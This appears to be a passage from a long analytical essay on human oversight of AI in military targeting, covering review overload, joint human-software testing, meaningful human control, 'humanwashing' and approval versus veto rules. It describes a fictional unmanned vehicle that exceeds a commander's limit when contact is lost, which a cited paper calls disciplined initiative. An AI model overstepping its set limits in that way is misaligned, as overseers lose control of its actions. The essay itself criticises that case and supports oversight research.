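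Speeding up one step creates pressure to speed up the next, which might be called automation momentum. When analysts took a week to find a target, an hour of review hardly mattered. Once software finds targets in seconds, that hour is the slowest step and looks like the obvious one to cut, even though the enemy is no faster. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, describes the result as a ceiling, because the cycle runs at human speed as long as a human decides. Officials can still refuse at each step, because one of them has to buy the software, shorten the review or sign the change of policy.

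### Should the machine decide?

A week after their first essay on overload, Hill and Gerras argued that the United States should develop AI that makes lethal decisions itself and test it in simulated battles against the best human experts. They also called for new arms control to keep such systems from spreading without safeguards. They expect Russia and China to build them anyway, partly because both countries' working-age populations are shrinking and partly because their rulers have reason to fear their own soldiers.

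Testing machines against experts is sensible, but the overload argument doesn't support the rest of the conclusion. It shows only that a person with 20 seconds adds very little. To justify letting the machine decide, the tests would have to show that it does at least as well as a person with a reasonable amount of time. Even a lower error rate than the human's might not be enough if the machine strikes far more often. A machine that is wrong about 5% of 1,000 targets makes 50 mistakes, ten times as many as a person who is wrong about 10% of 50.

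Armies also tend to want autonomy most where it is less reliable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that autonomy is valuable in some conditions, such as when an enemy has jammed communications, but warns that current models are most fragile in those same conditions. If jamming cuts a weapon's radio link, the operator can no longer correct it. The paper asks Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions.

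*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgment by examining an incident in which it failed. In August 2009, Ramos commanded a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and the platoon's snipers and a machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if software had compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, but still wants a person to make the decision.

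The incident shows that several sources can agree and all be wrong, which should worry anyone who plans to let software act on the same sources. It can't show that humans judge better than machines. Ramos also makes a useful distinction between environments. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but a city street in wartime is full of civilians, rubble and people trying to deceive the sensors. Ramos goes further, claiming that AI is structurally unable to replace human judgment in close combat. That is a forecast about a fast-changing technology, and the essay supports it with argument and experience rather than tests.

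Keeping a human decision means that some launchers will escape while an officer thinks. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a hurried mistake would do. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, colleagues of Hill and Gerras at the Army War College, draw on repeated wargames to warn that machines may rush people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous. A wargame can reveal such a pattern without showing how often it would occur in a real war. Accepting the loss makes sense only if the officer can actually think in the time available.

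### More reviewers or fewer recommendations

An overloaded headquarters can also change the two sides of the load formula. The simplest way is to add reviewers, which works when the flow is fixed, as the step from 21 people to 25 showed. Adding reviewers works less well when the flow keeps growing. Naito proves that if work grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, work will eventually exceed capacity, however large the initial margin. With growth of 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that moment by only 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time before work exceeds capacity.

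Headcount can also overstate a team's capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo count only the attention of people who can do the scarce part of the work, such as senior specialists. A headquarters that adds twenty junior analysts but has one lawyer may only shift the backlog to the lawyer. Better checking tools also raise capacity, but in the same model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing its output and repairing its expected errors takes people less time than doing the whole job themselves, no matter how quickly it produces a first draft.

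The alternative is to slow the flow of recommendations. Naito developed the growth argument for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit anything, and excludes cases in which an institution controls its own workload. Most planned strikes are excluded, because the headquarters runs the software that produces the recommendations. It can limit their number to what its reviewers can handle far more easily than a patent office can turn away applicants. An air defence crew can't limit its workload this way, because the enemy decides how many missiles arrive.

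Giving an operator every waiting task at once does not always get the most work done. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) models an operator whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been. A simple rule that released a new task only when the operator was in a fit state to take it kept the queue stable at the highest arrival rate any rule could handle. The proof concerns a stylized operator, and no rule can keep the queue stable above that rate.

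The harder problem is who decides which recommendations wait. The limit saves reviewers little work if they have to read all 1,000 to choose the 200 they will study, but if the software chooses, nobody reviews the other 800. Naito proposes rationing by features that a clerk could count without judging the content. For targets, those might include the age of the latest photograph or the number of independent sources. This would miss some valuable targets, so a commander would need a way to move an urgent one forward. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) suggests slowing decisions more selectively, with mandatory human review when a decision risks escalation and a built-in delay for the most dangerous ones.

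For planned strikes, slowing the flow of recommendations is the most convincing of these options because it gives the officer time to think and requires no new technology. It does little to help a ship's crew under missile attack. They need a machine that engineers have already tested thoroughly and a commander who decides in advance when to switch it on.

### Does an enemy without human review have to win?

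The main objection to slowing down is that the enemy might not do the same. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall extends the usual military argument for deciding faster than the enemy to rule out waiting for an officer's approval.

The argument is strongest in cyber defence. The Cipher Brief article cites a tracker of how long attackers take, on average, to exploit a software flaw after it becomes public. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A human who spends two days approving a repair would often be too late, and if the repair is wrong, engineers can usually undo it. Human approval can also come too late when a missile will hit a ship in forty seconds, but shooting down an airliner by mistake cannot be undone.

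Strikes on land involve more than decision speed. Suppose side A strikes 1,000 targets a day without review and 80 percent of them are valid, while side B reviews its targets, strikes 400 and gets 95 percent right. Side A hits 800 valid targets to side B's 380, and may well win if it has weapons to spare. If each side has only 400 weapons, side A hits 320 valid targets and side B hits 380. Side A also wastes 80 weapons on empty buildings or civilians, while side B wastes 20. Real wars are far more complicated, and hitting the right 200 targets in the first hour might decide one. But the example shows that the advantage of skipping review depends on how accurate the unreviewed machine is and how many weapons are available. An enemy who learns that nobody checks the machine can also use decoys to make it less accurate.

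Other parts of a strike can take longer than human review. If an aircraft needs nine minutes to reach the target, an officer can spend most of that time reviewing the strike without delaying it.

Officers who say that the faster side wins usually appeal to John Boyd's OODA loop, but *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that they have simplified Boyd. He put most weight on orientation, the step in which people use experience and culture to make sense of what they see, and which shapes all the others. A side that misreads the situation makes its mistakes sooner if it acts quickly. Speed still matters, since two sides that understand the situation equally well can differ in how fast they act on it.

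A weaker version of the objection is harder to answer. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from a European policy think tank, argues that ethical limits on one side alone impose unequal burdens, and that states can defend them strategically only if they come with international commitments that others can verify. Verification would be difficult because satellite images, which can be used to count missile silos, don't show how long an officer spent reviewing a target folder. Review sometimes makes an army miss a target that a less careful enemy would have hit. But an army must still take feasible precautions when its enemy does not, and checking planned strikes also helps it waste fewer weapons and kill fewer people by mistake.

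## The argument that human, algorithm and interaction form one system

Even an officer with half an hour for each target can make the software's recommendations worse, by refusing good ones and approving bad ones. A headquarters that has slowed the flow of targets therefore still has to find out whether its officers and software decide better together than either would alone. Researchers in several fields argue that nobody can learn this by examining the officer and the software separately. Put together, their case has five steps:

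1. An army should care most about its final decisions, such as which buildings it strikes, and the officer and the software produce those decisions together.
2. Each changes what the other contributes. A recommendation affects what the officer looks at and doubts, and good advice achieves nothing if the officer rejects it.
3. The accuracy of the officer alone and of the software alone therefore doesn't determine how accurate they are together.
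4. The officer's practical ability to intervene also depends on the combination, because it depends on what the screen shows and how fast recommendations arrive.
5. When the parts don't determine a result, people have to examine the whole. Armed forces should therefore design, test and judge the officer, the software and their interaction as one system.

Simple arithmetic establishes step 3. The conclusion is less secure, partly because "judge" can mean either evaluating a system or blaming someone for what it did.

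### From control rooms to targeting

The idea grew out of research on nuclear power plants around the time of the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) recounts how the psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods came to study operators, their tools and their surroundings together, because researchers can't study the three separately and then add up the results. In 1983 Hollnagel and Woods began calling this combination a joint cognitive system. Hollnagel defines a cognitive system as one that can control what it does, and a joint cognitive system as two or more systems considered together, at least one of which is cognitive. An officer using Maven fits this definition, as does a whole headquarters.

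Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), applied the idea to software that recommends solutions, and concluded that a decision system is "not merely the sum of its parts". Builders of such software usually asked only how often it was right. They left users to enter the data and filter out bad answers, although there was very little research on how well people do that. Users are also responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the machine. Woods warned that if a mistaken override would have too severe consequences for them, they may never overrule it, or may reject everything it recommends to be safe.

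Early models supported this conclusion. They treated an automatic alarm and a human operator as two decision-makers in series. The pair could do much better or much worse than the alarm alone, depending mainly on how readily the alarm went off and how busy the operator was. A more sensitive alarm may detect more faults in the laboratory, but operators may catch fewer in the control room if they start ignoring it because of false alarms.

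In *Cognitive systems*, Bade (2008) explains two ways of using a machine that Hollnagel and Woods distinguish in their 2005 book. A machine can amplify what a person does, as binoculars do for a scout. It can also interpret the world for the person, who then knows only what the machine displays. An officer who zooms in on a photograph of a warehouse is using the machine as an amplifier, but one who sees only the label "ammunition store" depends on its interpretation.

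*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) applies this line of thought to targeting under the name "distributed agency". Bode, a professor of international relations, argues that when people work with AI, agency (the capacity to make choices and act) emerges from their interaction, and that some practices leave the human more of it than others. Bode mainly criticises the habit of listing what humans and machines each do best and dividing the work accordingly, a principle that the UK defence ministry adopted in a 2018 concept note. Such lists assume that each side's strengths stay fixed. But when an analyst switches from searching images to checking labels, the new job is to review mostly correct answers, and people are bad at staying alert for that.

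Hollnagel and Woods were concerned with how well a combination of people and machines performs. Bode goes further, arguing that the power to act lies partly in the relation between them. Peter Layton goes further still in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, calling human-machine teams "truly new actors" in war. Layton suggests that software gives more weight to whatever it can count, and so may have nudged Ukraine towards a war of attrition in 2023, but concedes that nobody can prove this. Even without these larger claims, there is a case for testing people and software together if the software changes what the officer decides.

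### A hundred buildings

Suppose software recommends strikes on 100 buildings, of which 90 are military and 10 are civilian. The software alone is right 90 times. An officer who studies the same files without seeing the recommendations is right 80 times, correctly identifying 80% of each kind (72 military buildings and 8 civilian ones).

Now the officer sees the recommendations and may override them. The pair's score is the software's score, plus the errors the officer catches, minus the correct recommendations the officer overrides. A selective officer catches 8 of the 10 errors and overrides 5 correct recommendations, so the pair scores 90 + 8 − 5 = 93, better than either alone. An erratic officer catches 3 errors and overrides 15 correct recommendations, so the pair scores 90 + 3 − 15 = 78, worse than either alone.

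| Who decides | Right out of 100 | Civilian buildings struck | Military targets refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Officer alone | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Selective officer with software | 93 | 2 | 5 |
| Erratic officer with software | 78 | 7 | 15 |

Both officers would score 80 on their own, so the difference comes entirely from how they use the advice. The selective officer still catches all 8 errors that an officer working alone would catch, but follows the advice on 13 of the 18 military targets that such an officer would wrongly refuse. One person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion in a single shift. The erratic officer shows the first by accepting 5 errors that an officer working alone would have caught, and the second by rejecting 15 correct recommendations.

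A commander who knows only the two separate scores, 90 and 80, can predict very little about the pair's score. Even if the pair always settles on an answer that the officer or the software would have given alone, it could score anything from 70 to 100. If the two never erred on the same building, the pair would score 100 by always picking the right answer when they disagreed, and 70 by always picking the wrong one.

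The total also doesn't show which mistakes the pair makes. The erratic officer and the software have the lowest score in the table, but they strike three fewer civilian buildings than the software alone. An army that considers striking one civilian building worse than refusing five military targets should prefer that pair to the unsupervised software, and should prefer the officer without the software to both.

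### Shared mistakes

How much an officer can add depends on whether the officer and the software make the same mistakes. If the officer's 20 errors included all 10 of the software's, the officer could catch none of them, and no way of choosing between their answers would get more than 90 right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a more general limit for rules that combine two answers according to how confident each side is. If the two members' errors overlap beyond a certain threshold, no such rule can beat the better member alone. The paper's simple formula for the threshold is exact only when both members do little better than guessing, so it shouldn't be used to set a standard for targeting software. Still, an officer who looks again at the satellite image that misled the software is likely to be misled too, and would learn more from a different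 source, such as a report from someone who has seen the building.

The limit doesn't apply when discussion produces a new answer. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a human and an AI system can settle on an option that neither proposed at first. An officer might respond to a recommended strike by asking for another photograph or moving the strike to an hour when the street is empty. A test that allows only "approve" and "refuse" would miss that contribution.

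Careful people, not just the erratic officer, can end up in a pair that does worse than either member. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) assume that every member is perfectly calibrated, so when a member reports 90 percent confidence, it is right 90 percent of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning the members' probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident, will in some situations do worse than the least accurate member, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same member.

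Confidence can mislead exactly where two members of a team disagree. Suppose an officer is 90 percent confident about each of 100 buildings and is right about 90 of them. The software disagrees about 12, including all 10 of the officer's mistakes. The officer is therefore right about only 2 of the 12 disputed buildings, despite being 90 percent confident about each. Nobody could discover this from either one's record alone.

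The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations arise, and it allows one safe arrangement, in which one member always decides except when another is completely certain. An officer who overrides the software only when certain that a building is a hospital can only improve the result. However, 95 percent confidence isn't enough for the guarantee, and few facts in a target folder are beyond doubt. Peng and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing the safety of any more ambitious arrangement requires data on how the members' answers vary with each other and with the truth.

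### What a test has to measure

An army that buys software on accuracy alone may choose the wrong product. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, trained models on several real datasets and calculated how well each would serve a person who could either accept a recommendation or redo the task, with a penalty for redoing it. The most accurate model didn't always give the best expected result.

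To see why, suppose an officer has time to re-examine 20 of 100 files and gets 16 of them right. One program gets 90 of the 100 files right, but its confidence scores are useless, so its 10 errors are spread evenly and only 2 fall among the 20 files it marks as doubtful. It gets 72 of the other 80 right, so the pair scores 72 + 16 = 88. A second program gets only 86 files right, but 12 of its 14 errors fall among the 20 it marks as doubtful. It gets 78 of the other 80 right, so the pair scores 78 + 16 = 94. Those doubtful files may be harder for the officer too, but even if the officer got only 12 of them right, the pair would score 90.

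Step 5 of the argument still needs a qualification, because a model can sometimes predict how the whole system will perform. Guo and colleagues' model made predictions for human-AI pairs labelling images, and these had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual results. But the model uses how much the two sides' errors coincide, which researchers can measure only by giving both the same cases. It also describes a rule for merging answers, and an officer under pressure may not follow any rule. A model can reduce the number of joint tests an army needs, but it can't replace them all. These tests are worth running because a meta-analysis of 106 studies found that combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

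Testing the parts is still useful for finding what to repair. Harris (2013), in *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations*, sees almost a contradiction in designing a joint system, because the theory is about the whole system while engineers have to break a design into parts. The example suggests that engineers can do both, since the score of 78 shows that the pair is failing and the counts of 3 errors caught and 15 wrong overrides show where.

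### Tracking and tracing

A high score doesn't show that people control the system. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) draw on philosophical work on free will to propose two necessary conditions for such control. Like Nadibaidze and colleagues, they deny that having a person in the loop is enough.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If children were in the building, the system would have to register them and the plan would have to change. Tracking concerns what would happen if the facts were different, which a list of past successes can't show. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies perfectly but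 was found to rely on snow in the background. Targeting software might likewise recognise ammunition stores by the lorries parked outside, and then mistake a bakery with lorries outside for one. Testers could check for tracking by giving officers and software two files that differ in one relevant fact, such as a clinic's sign above the door, and seeing whether the decision changes.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but,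 for lack of training, overestimates the weapon. The weapon is therefore outside meaningful human control, even if everyone involved means well.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system lawful or good. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has full control of it, and is guilty because of that control. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons should count. An officer may want to spare a building that the headquarters' casualty threshold allows the force to strike, and the system can't follow both. Someone has to settle that disagreement on moral and legal grounds before engineers can test for tracking.

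### Does anyone remain responsible?

If the decision belongs to a joint system, an officer who approved a strike on a clinic could blame the system, but international law requires human beings who can be held accountable. The risk begins before any trial. *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, which Bode's research project AutoNorms sent to the United Nations, warns that distributed agency could let people feel less morally responsible for decisions about other people's lives.

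The objection succeeds if the argument is read as concluding that a system can bear blame, because the five steps don't show that. But the argument doesn't need that conclusion, because engineers can test a larger unit than a court punishes. A road-safety laboratory can study a driver and a car together, and a judge can still convict the driver. Bode also insists that we can recognise distributed agency and still demand high-quality human decisions.

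Looking only at the last person in the chain also leads to unfair blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The major with thirty recommendations waiting could easily be blamed this way. Examining the whole system would show who set the pace and who bought software that hid the photographs.

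Tracing helps to find those people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot may have no time to think in an emergency, but had a duty beforehand to check, or have others check, that the aircraft would allow the right action. The designers had a duty to make that check possible. By the same reasoning, an officer should ask at the start of a shift how many targets will arrive and what evidence the screen will show. If the officer objects and the commander orders the work to continue, much of the responsibility moves to the commander.

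The condition has a weakness because one suitable person anywhere in the chain satisfies it. That person might be a designer in another country who cannot stop a strike. Before an operation, armed forces could go further by naming a commander who has seen the results of the joint tests and has the power to suspend the system. This would also reduce the risk of a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

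### Where does the system end?

The officer depends on analysts, who depend on companies that supply images, and a commander sets the pace for all of them. If the system included everything that affects a decision, testers would have to test the whole army. Bode adds that a decision seldom involves only one officer and one machine, because many people and AI systems interact at once, which makes testing harder still.

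Harris reports that Hollnagel answered by picturing the joint systems around an airliner as layers of an onion. The pilots and their instruments form one layer, and wider parts of the air transport system form others. Investigators choose the layer that fits their question. *Work with technology* likewise calls the choice of how much to include "entirely pragmatic".

That is a reasonable answer for a researcher, but it lets an army or a contractor cheat. A contractor could test a rested officer with ten files and leave out the queue, or test the officer and the screen but leave out the analyst who supplies old photographs. Testers can limit this by stating the system's boundary in advance and including anything whose alteration would probably change the officer's decisions. For approving a planned strike, the system would normally include the queue, the age of the images and the commander's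 instructions about speed, but not the factory that made the screen.

The boundary of a joint system can also move. Hollnagel's *Flight decks and free flight* (2007) describes how a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes, with less direction from the ground, would change the pilots' tasks, the structure of the work and the boundaries of the joint systems. When the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from Maven, the joint system changed even though the officers stayed, so earlier results about how well the officers caught the software's mistakes may no longer have applied.

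The system also extends over time. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, argue that armed forces have to protect human agency from before development begins until the review after use. A test of the final approval can't protect agency throughout that period, but it can reveal that something went wrong earlier.

### The cost of testing people and software together

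Joint tests cost more than running software on a stored set of images because they need trained officers, and every change of model, screen or pace creates another combination to test. They also need many cases. In the example, the selective officer made 13 overrides and 8 of them were right. If each override had an even chance of being right, 8 or more out of 13 would still be right about 29 percent of the time. A test with 100 buildings is therefore too small to show that this officer improves on the software.

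But the same small test can expose a bad combination. The erratic officer was right in only 3 of 18 overrides. If each override had an even chance of being right, a result that poor would occur less than half a percent of the time. An army could start with small tests to find harmful combinations, and run larger ones only where the first results look good. In a test with 1,000 buildings and the same proportions, the selective officer would make 80 right overrides and 50 wrong ones, a result that chance would produce less than once in a hundred tests. At half an hour per file, this test would take 500 hours, or 25 hours each for twenty officers. That is expensive, but it costs far less than a system that thousands of people will use.

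Accurate software makes it harder to test whether officers catch its errors, because 1,000 cases contain only 10 errors if the software is right 99 percent of the time. Testers can plant more errors, but officers who meet an error every few minutes will probably be more alert than officers who meet one a week, so the test may overstate how well officers catch errors in real work. Sanderson describes a compromise that Woods and colleagues call a staged world. Qualified people use their usual tools on realistic problems, in a situation that researchers have arranged to include the difficult moments. This costs less than waiting for those moments in real work, though it can't reproduce the fear and fatigue of a war.

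### The token human

If a human signature is enough to satisfy the rules, a supplier or an agency can skip testing people and software together. It can mention a human in the loop to make a system look safe, without showing what that human achieves. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call this practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are.

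Wilson and colleagues find a legal motive for this in Europe. Some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a proposed AI liability law, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. In both cases an organisation could reduce its obligations by adding a person, however little that person did. Directive 3000.09 creates a similar incentive, since software that lets an officer select the targets appears to fall outside the directive's tests.

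They also think the phrase "in the loop" is misleading. Someone kept "in the loop" by colleagues receives information and normally doesn't have to act, while a person in a control loop is there to change what the machine does. An officer who receives a list of targets and presses "approve" may be in the loop only in the first sense, although the public will probably assume the second.

The charge could also apply to talk of joint systems and teams, because "team" suggests that both members contribute. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect. In the 100-building example, an officer who approves everything leaves the score at 90 and all 10 civilian buildings on the list. Testers can't identify such an officer from approval rates alone, so they have to plant errors. They have to do this at the officer's usual pace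 and hours, because someone who catches 8 errors out of 10 on a quiet morning may catch none at the end of a night shift.

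## How shared decision systems are designed

If an army plants errors in a list of targets and its officers miss most of them, the design has to change. Designers choose which tasks to automate, when a person exercises judgment, what happens if nobody answers, what the reviewer sees, and how someone can refuse or stop a strike. Then they have to test the result. The early choices limit the later ones. For example, if strikes go ahead by default when nobody answers, even an excellent screen does little for an officer who is looking at another file.

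### Dividing the work

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages and give each its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Sheridan had helped to draw up a single ten-level scale in 1978, but a single scale suggests that more automation always means less human control. With four scales, a designer can automate the search for targets heavily and still leave the decision to a person. For the warehouse, the two ends of each scale might look like this:

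| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An analyst requests each image | Software collects images and directs drones to take more |
| Analysing it | An analyst works out what the building is | Software labels it "ammunition store" |
| Deciding | An officer chooses the target and the weapon | Software chooses both |
| Acting | A crew flies to the target and releases the weapon | A weapon flies there and strikes without further input |

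Maven automates much of the gathering and analysis of information. It also automates part of the decision by ranking the available weapons, but a user still orders the strike.

Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to judge each level of automation mainly by its effects on people, such as their workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a mistake are secondary criteria. They put the effects on people first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an analyst who has not searched an image by hand for a year may be worse at noticing a wrong label.

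The four stages are a good checklist, but they depend on each other, because the analysis limits what the officer can choose. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, a critic of models like this one, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems and that their predictions often don't match real life. A designer can therefore use the stages to list the choices, but not to predict whether an officer will catch a bad label.

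van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, divide the work by its moral weight instead. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and define a moral decision as one that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. People should make all of these decisions, with enough time and information to do so, while a machine may carry out a decision that a person has already made. A guided torpedo does that when it hits the ship its crew selected. A mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship has a little more room for interpretation, and an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has more still. van Diggelen and colleagues concede that there is no sharp boundary and that experts have to judge each case.

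This rule is difficult to apply to targeting software. The chapter rules out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, that would forbid software from labelling the warehouse, since the label affects whether people die. Yet the chapter accepts decision-support software that estimates collateral damage while a person decides. The two positions are consistent only if the person can examine the software's output and reject it, which depends on the screen and the time available.

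The chapter's most practical contribution is a set of ten "team design patterns", which are reusable ways of sharing tasks between people and machines. Suppose a surveillance drone is inspecting a village, and flying low would intrude on the residents' privacy. In one pattern, a person watches the video and takes over when civilians appear. In another, the person forbids low flight over civilians before take-off, and the drone follows that rule. A third adds a last-moment human check, and in a fourth the drone recognises a morally sensitive situation and calls for a person. In the most ambitious pattern, the drone uses a computational model of morality to decide for itself, though the chapter describes the technology for this as still in its infancy.

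The person watching the video has a dull job and may miss the civilians. A drone designed to call for help can do so only if it recognises them, so an error in its analysis also removes the human check.

### Deciding in advance

van Diggelen and colleagues call a decision made before the problem arises prior control, and one made as it arises realtime control. Realtime control can use the latest information but may leave no time to think. Prior control gives people time to think, but they have to guess what the situation will be. The chapter's advice is to make as many moral decisions as possible early and to use realtime control for last-minute changes.

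Limits set in advance can cover the area, the hours of operation, the types of target and the expected civilian harm. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the AutoPractices Project that Bode led, puts such limits first among its recommendations because early choices determine what people can do later. It warns that even senior commanders may have less influence than they think if designers and buyers have already settled the important questions.

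The Goalkeeper naval gun is an example of prior control working under favourable conditions. It can fire by itself at incoming missiles, but crews use that mode only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues would apply the same principle to armed land robots, allowing them on open battlefields and banning them in cities. If a system's behaviour is not acceptable in any setting, the principle leads to a complete ban.

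The main weakness of such limits is that they become outdated. Suppose that at six in the morning a commander authorizes software to direct strikes on missile launchers in a valley for twelve hours, because no civilians live there. At two in the afternoon, families fleeing a nearby town start driving through the valley. The order still allows the software to direct strikes, even though civilians are now present. If the chance of such a change is 5 percent each hour, the chance that the order still fits the facts is about 90 percent after two hours but only 54 percent after twelve.

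Shorter permissions reduce this risk but take more of the commander's time. If the commander renews the order every two hours and each renewal takes 20 minutes of study, the valley takes up two hours of the commander's day. The order could also lapse automatically when something observable changes, such as the number of vehicles on the road, if a sensor monitors the road. A rule that limits targets to tanks and similar objects stays valid longer, but the harm from hitting a tank may change completely when civilians arrive, so a strike near people still needs a last-minute check.

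### Commanding a machine by intent

Armies use mission command to direct subordinates they can't supervise. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risks and the result wanted, and subordinates choose how to achieve that result. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose applying this method to machines. They argue that meaningful human control, as usually understood, wastes the machine's speed and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, because it requires a person to supervise the system and be able to intervene. Under meaningful human command, the person specifies the intent, the limits and the events that the machine must report, and the machine acts on its own within those instructions.

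The paper illustrates this with a fictional rescue. A soldier is bleeding badly, and enemy air defences keep helicopters away, so the commander sends the casualty to hospital in an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes, with estimates of travel time, exposure to the enemy, energy use and mechanical risk. The commander chooses the partly hidden route, puts concealment before speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour will add more than 5 percent to the journey.

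When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, adding 2 to 3 percent, and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle asks for approval, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway along.

Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as disciplined initiative, the quality expected of human subordinates under mission command. It made sense in this story because waiting by the tree could have killed the soldier. But the machine exceeded its limit when nobody could answer. If the 5 percent had been a limit on civilian deaths and the vehicle had carried a missile, the same behaviour would have been unacceptable. Each limit therefore needs an instruction on whether the machine may exceed it when contact is lost. The machine can be allowed to exceed a limit on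 travel time, but it should not exceed one on harm to civilians, even if it misses an opportunity.

The evidence for the proposal is thin, and the good outcome in its story was invented. A 2020 assessment found that several principles of mission command, including shared understanding and initiative, applied to machines only in part. Hepworth and colleagues change these ratings to "yes", with some qualifications, relying on their story and on recent advances in AI. They also acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured a machine's understanding, although a commander who gives orders by intent depends on it. Today's language models can restate an order accurately, but that doesn't show how they will apply it when they meet an obstacle such as a fallen tree.

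In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, published by the US National Defense University, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a similar but smaller shift in the human's role. Their commander supervises from above the decision cycle, setting the intent and the criteria for engagement, while machines observe, interpret and act at their own speed. They return direct control to a person at the point of decision because they consider the loss of accountability too great a sacrifice for speed. A person therefore still decides on each use of force, but returns to a situation that machines have been interpreting without them and may need several minutes to catch up. The essay does not test whether people can do that in time.

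### If nobody answers

Suppose software identifies a lorry as a missile launcher, recommends a strike and gives a major 60 seconds to respond. If the major is "in the loop", the strike goes ahead only if the major approves it within that time. With the major "on the loop", it goes ahead unless the major vetoes it. Both rules give the same result if the major responds in time. If the major is on the phone and doesn't respond, the lorry is destroyed only under the veto rule, even if the software has misidentified it.

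The major has less than the full 60 seconds to decide. If noticing the alert takes 10 seconds and opening the file takes 15, 35 remain. Under a veto window, the refusal also has to reach the weapon. If that takes five seconds, the major has only 30 to decide, and a refusal sent in the last five seconds arrives too late to stop the strike. If the strike requires approval instead, a late answer only means losing the chance to strike.

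The difference between the two rules grows when the major is overloaded. Suppose 100 recommendations arrive, each with its own 60-second limit, and 90 are right. Assume that the major can't review them all in time but judges each one reviewed correctly, and that those reviewed are typical of the 100.

| Files reached in time | Required approval: valid / wrong strikes | Veto window: valid / wrong strikes |
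|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| 50 | 45 / 0 | 90 / 5 |
| 20 | 18 / 0 | 90 / 8 |

When reviewers are overloaded, the army misses valid targets if every strike requires approval, and it kills people who are not valid targets if strikes go ahead unless vetoed in time. A commander will notice the missed targets much sooner, because somebody will ask why 80 recommendations expired unanswered. Under a veto window, no files are left over and all 90 valid targets are hit, so the headquarters seems to work perfectly even when the major reads only one file in five.

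The table makes required approval look better than it is, because its figures hold only if the major reads each file before approving it. A major who approves all 100 files unread causes 10 wrong strikes, more than the 8 under the veto window. Required approval protects people only if the major can safely leave a file unanswered. A "not reviewed" button, with no penalty for using it, would help more than a reminder to be careful.

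A veto window may suit a ship's gun under missile attack, but not a strike on a warehouse. Even for the lorry, the software could instead pass an unanswered recommendation to a second officer, or hold fire and keep tracking the lorry.

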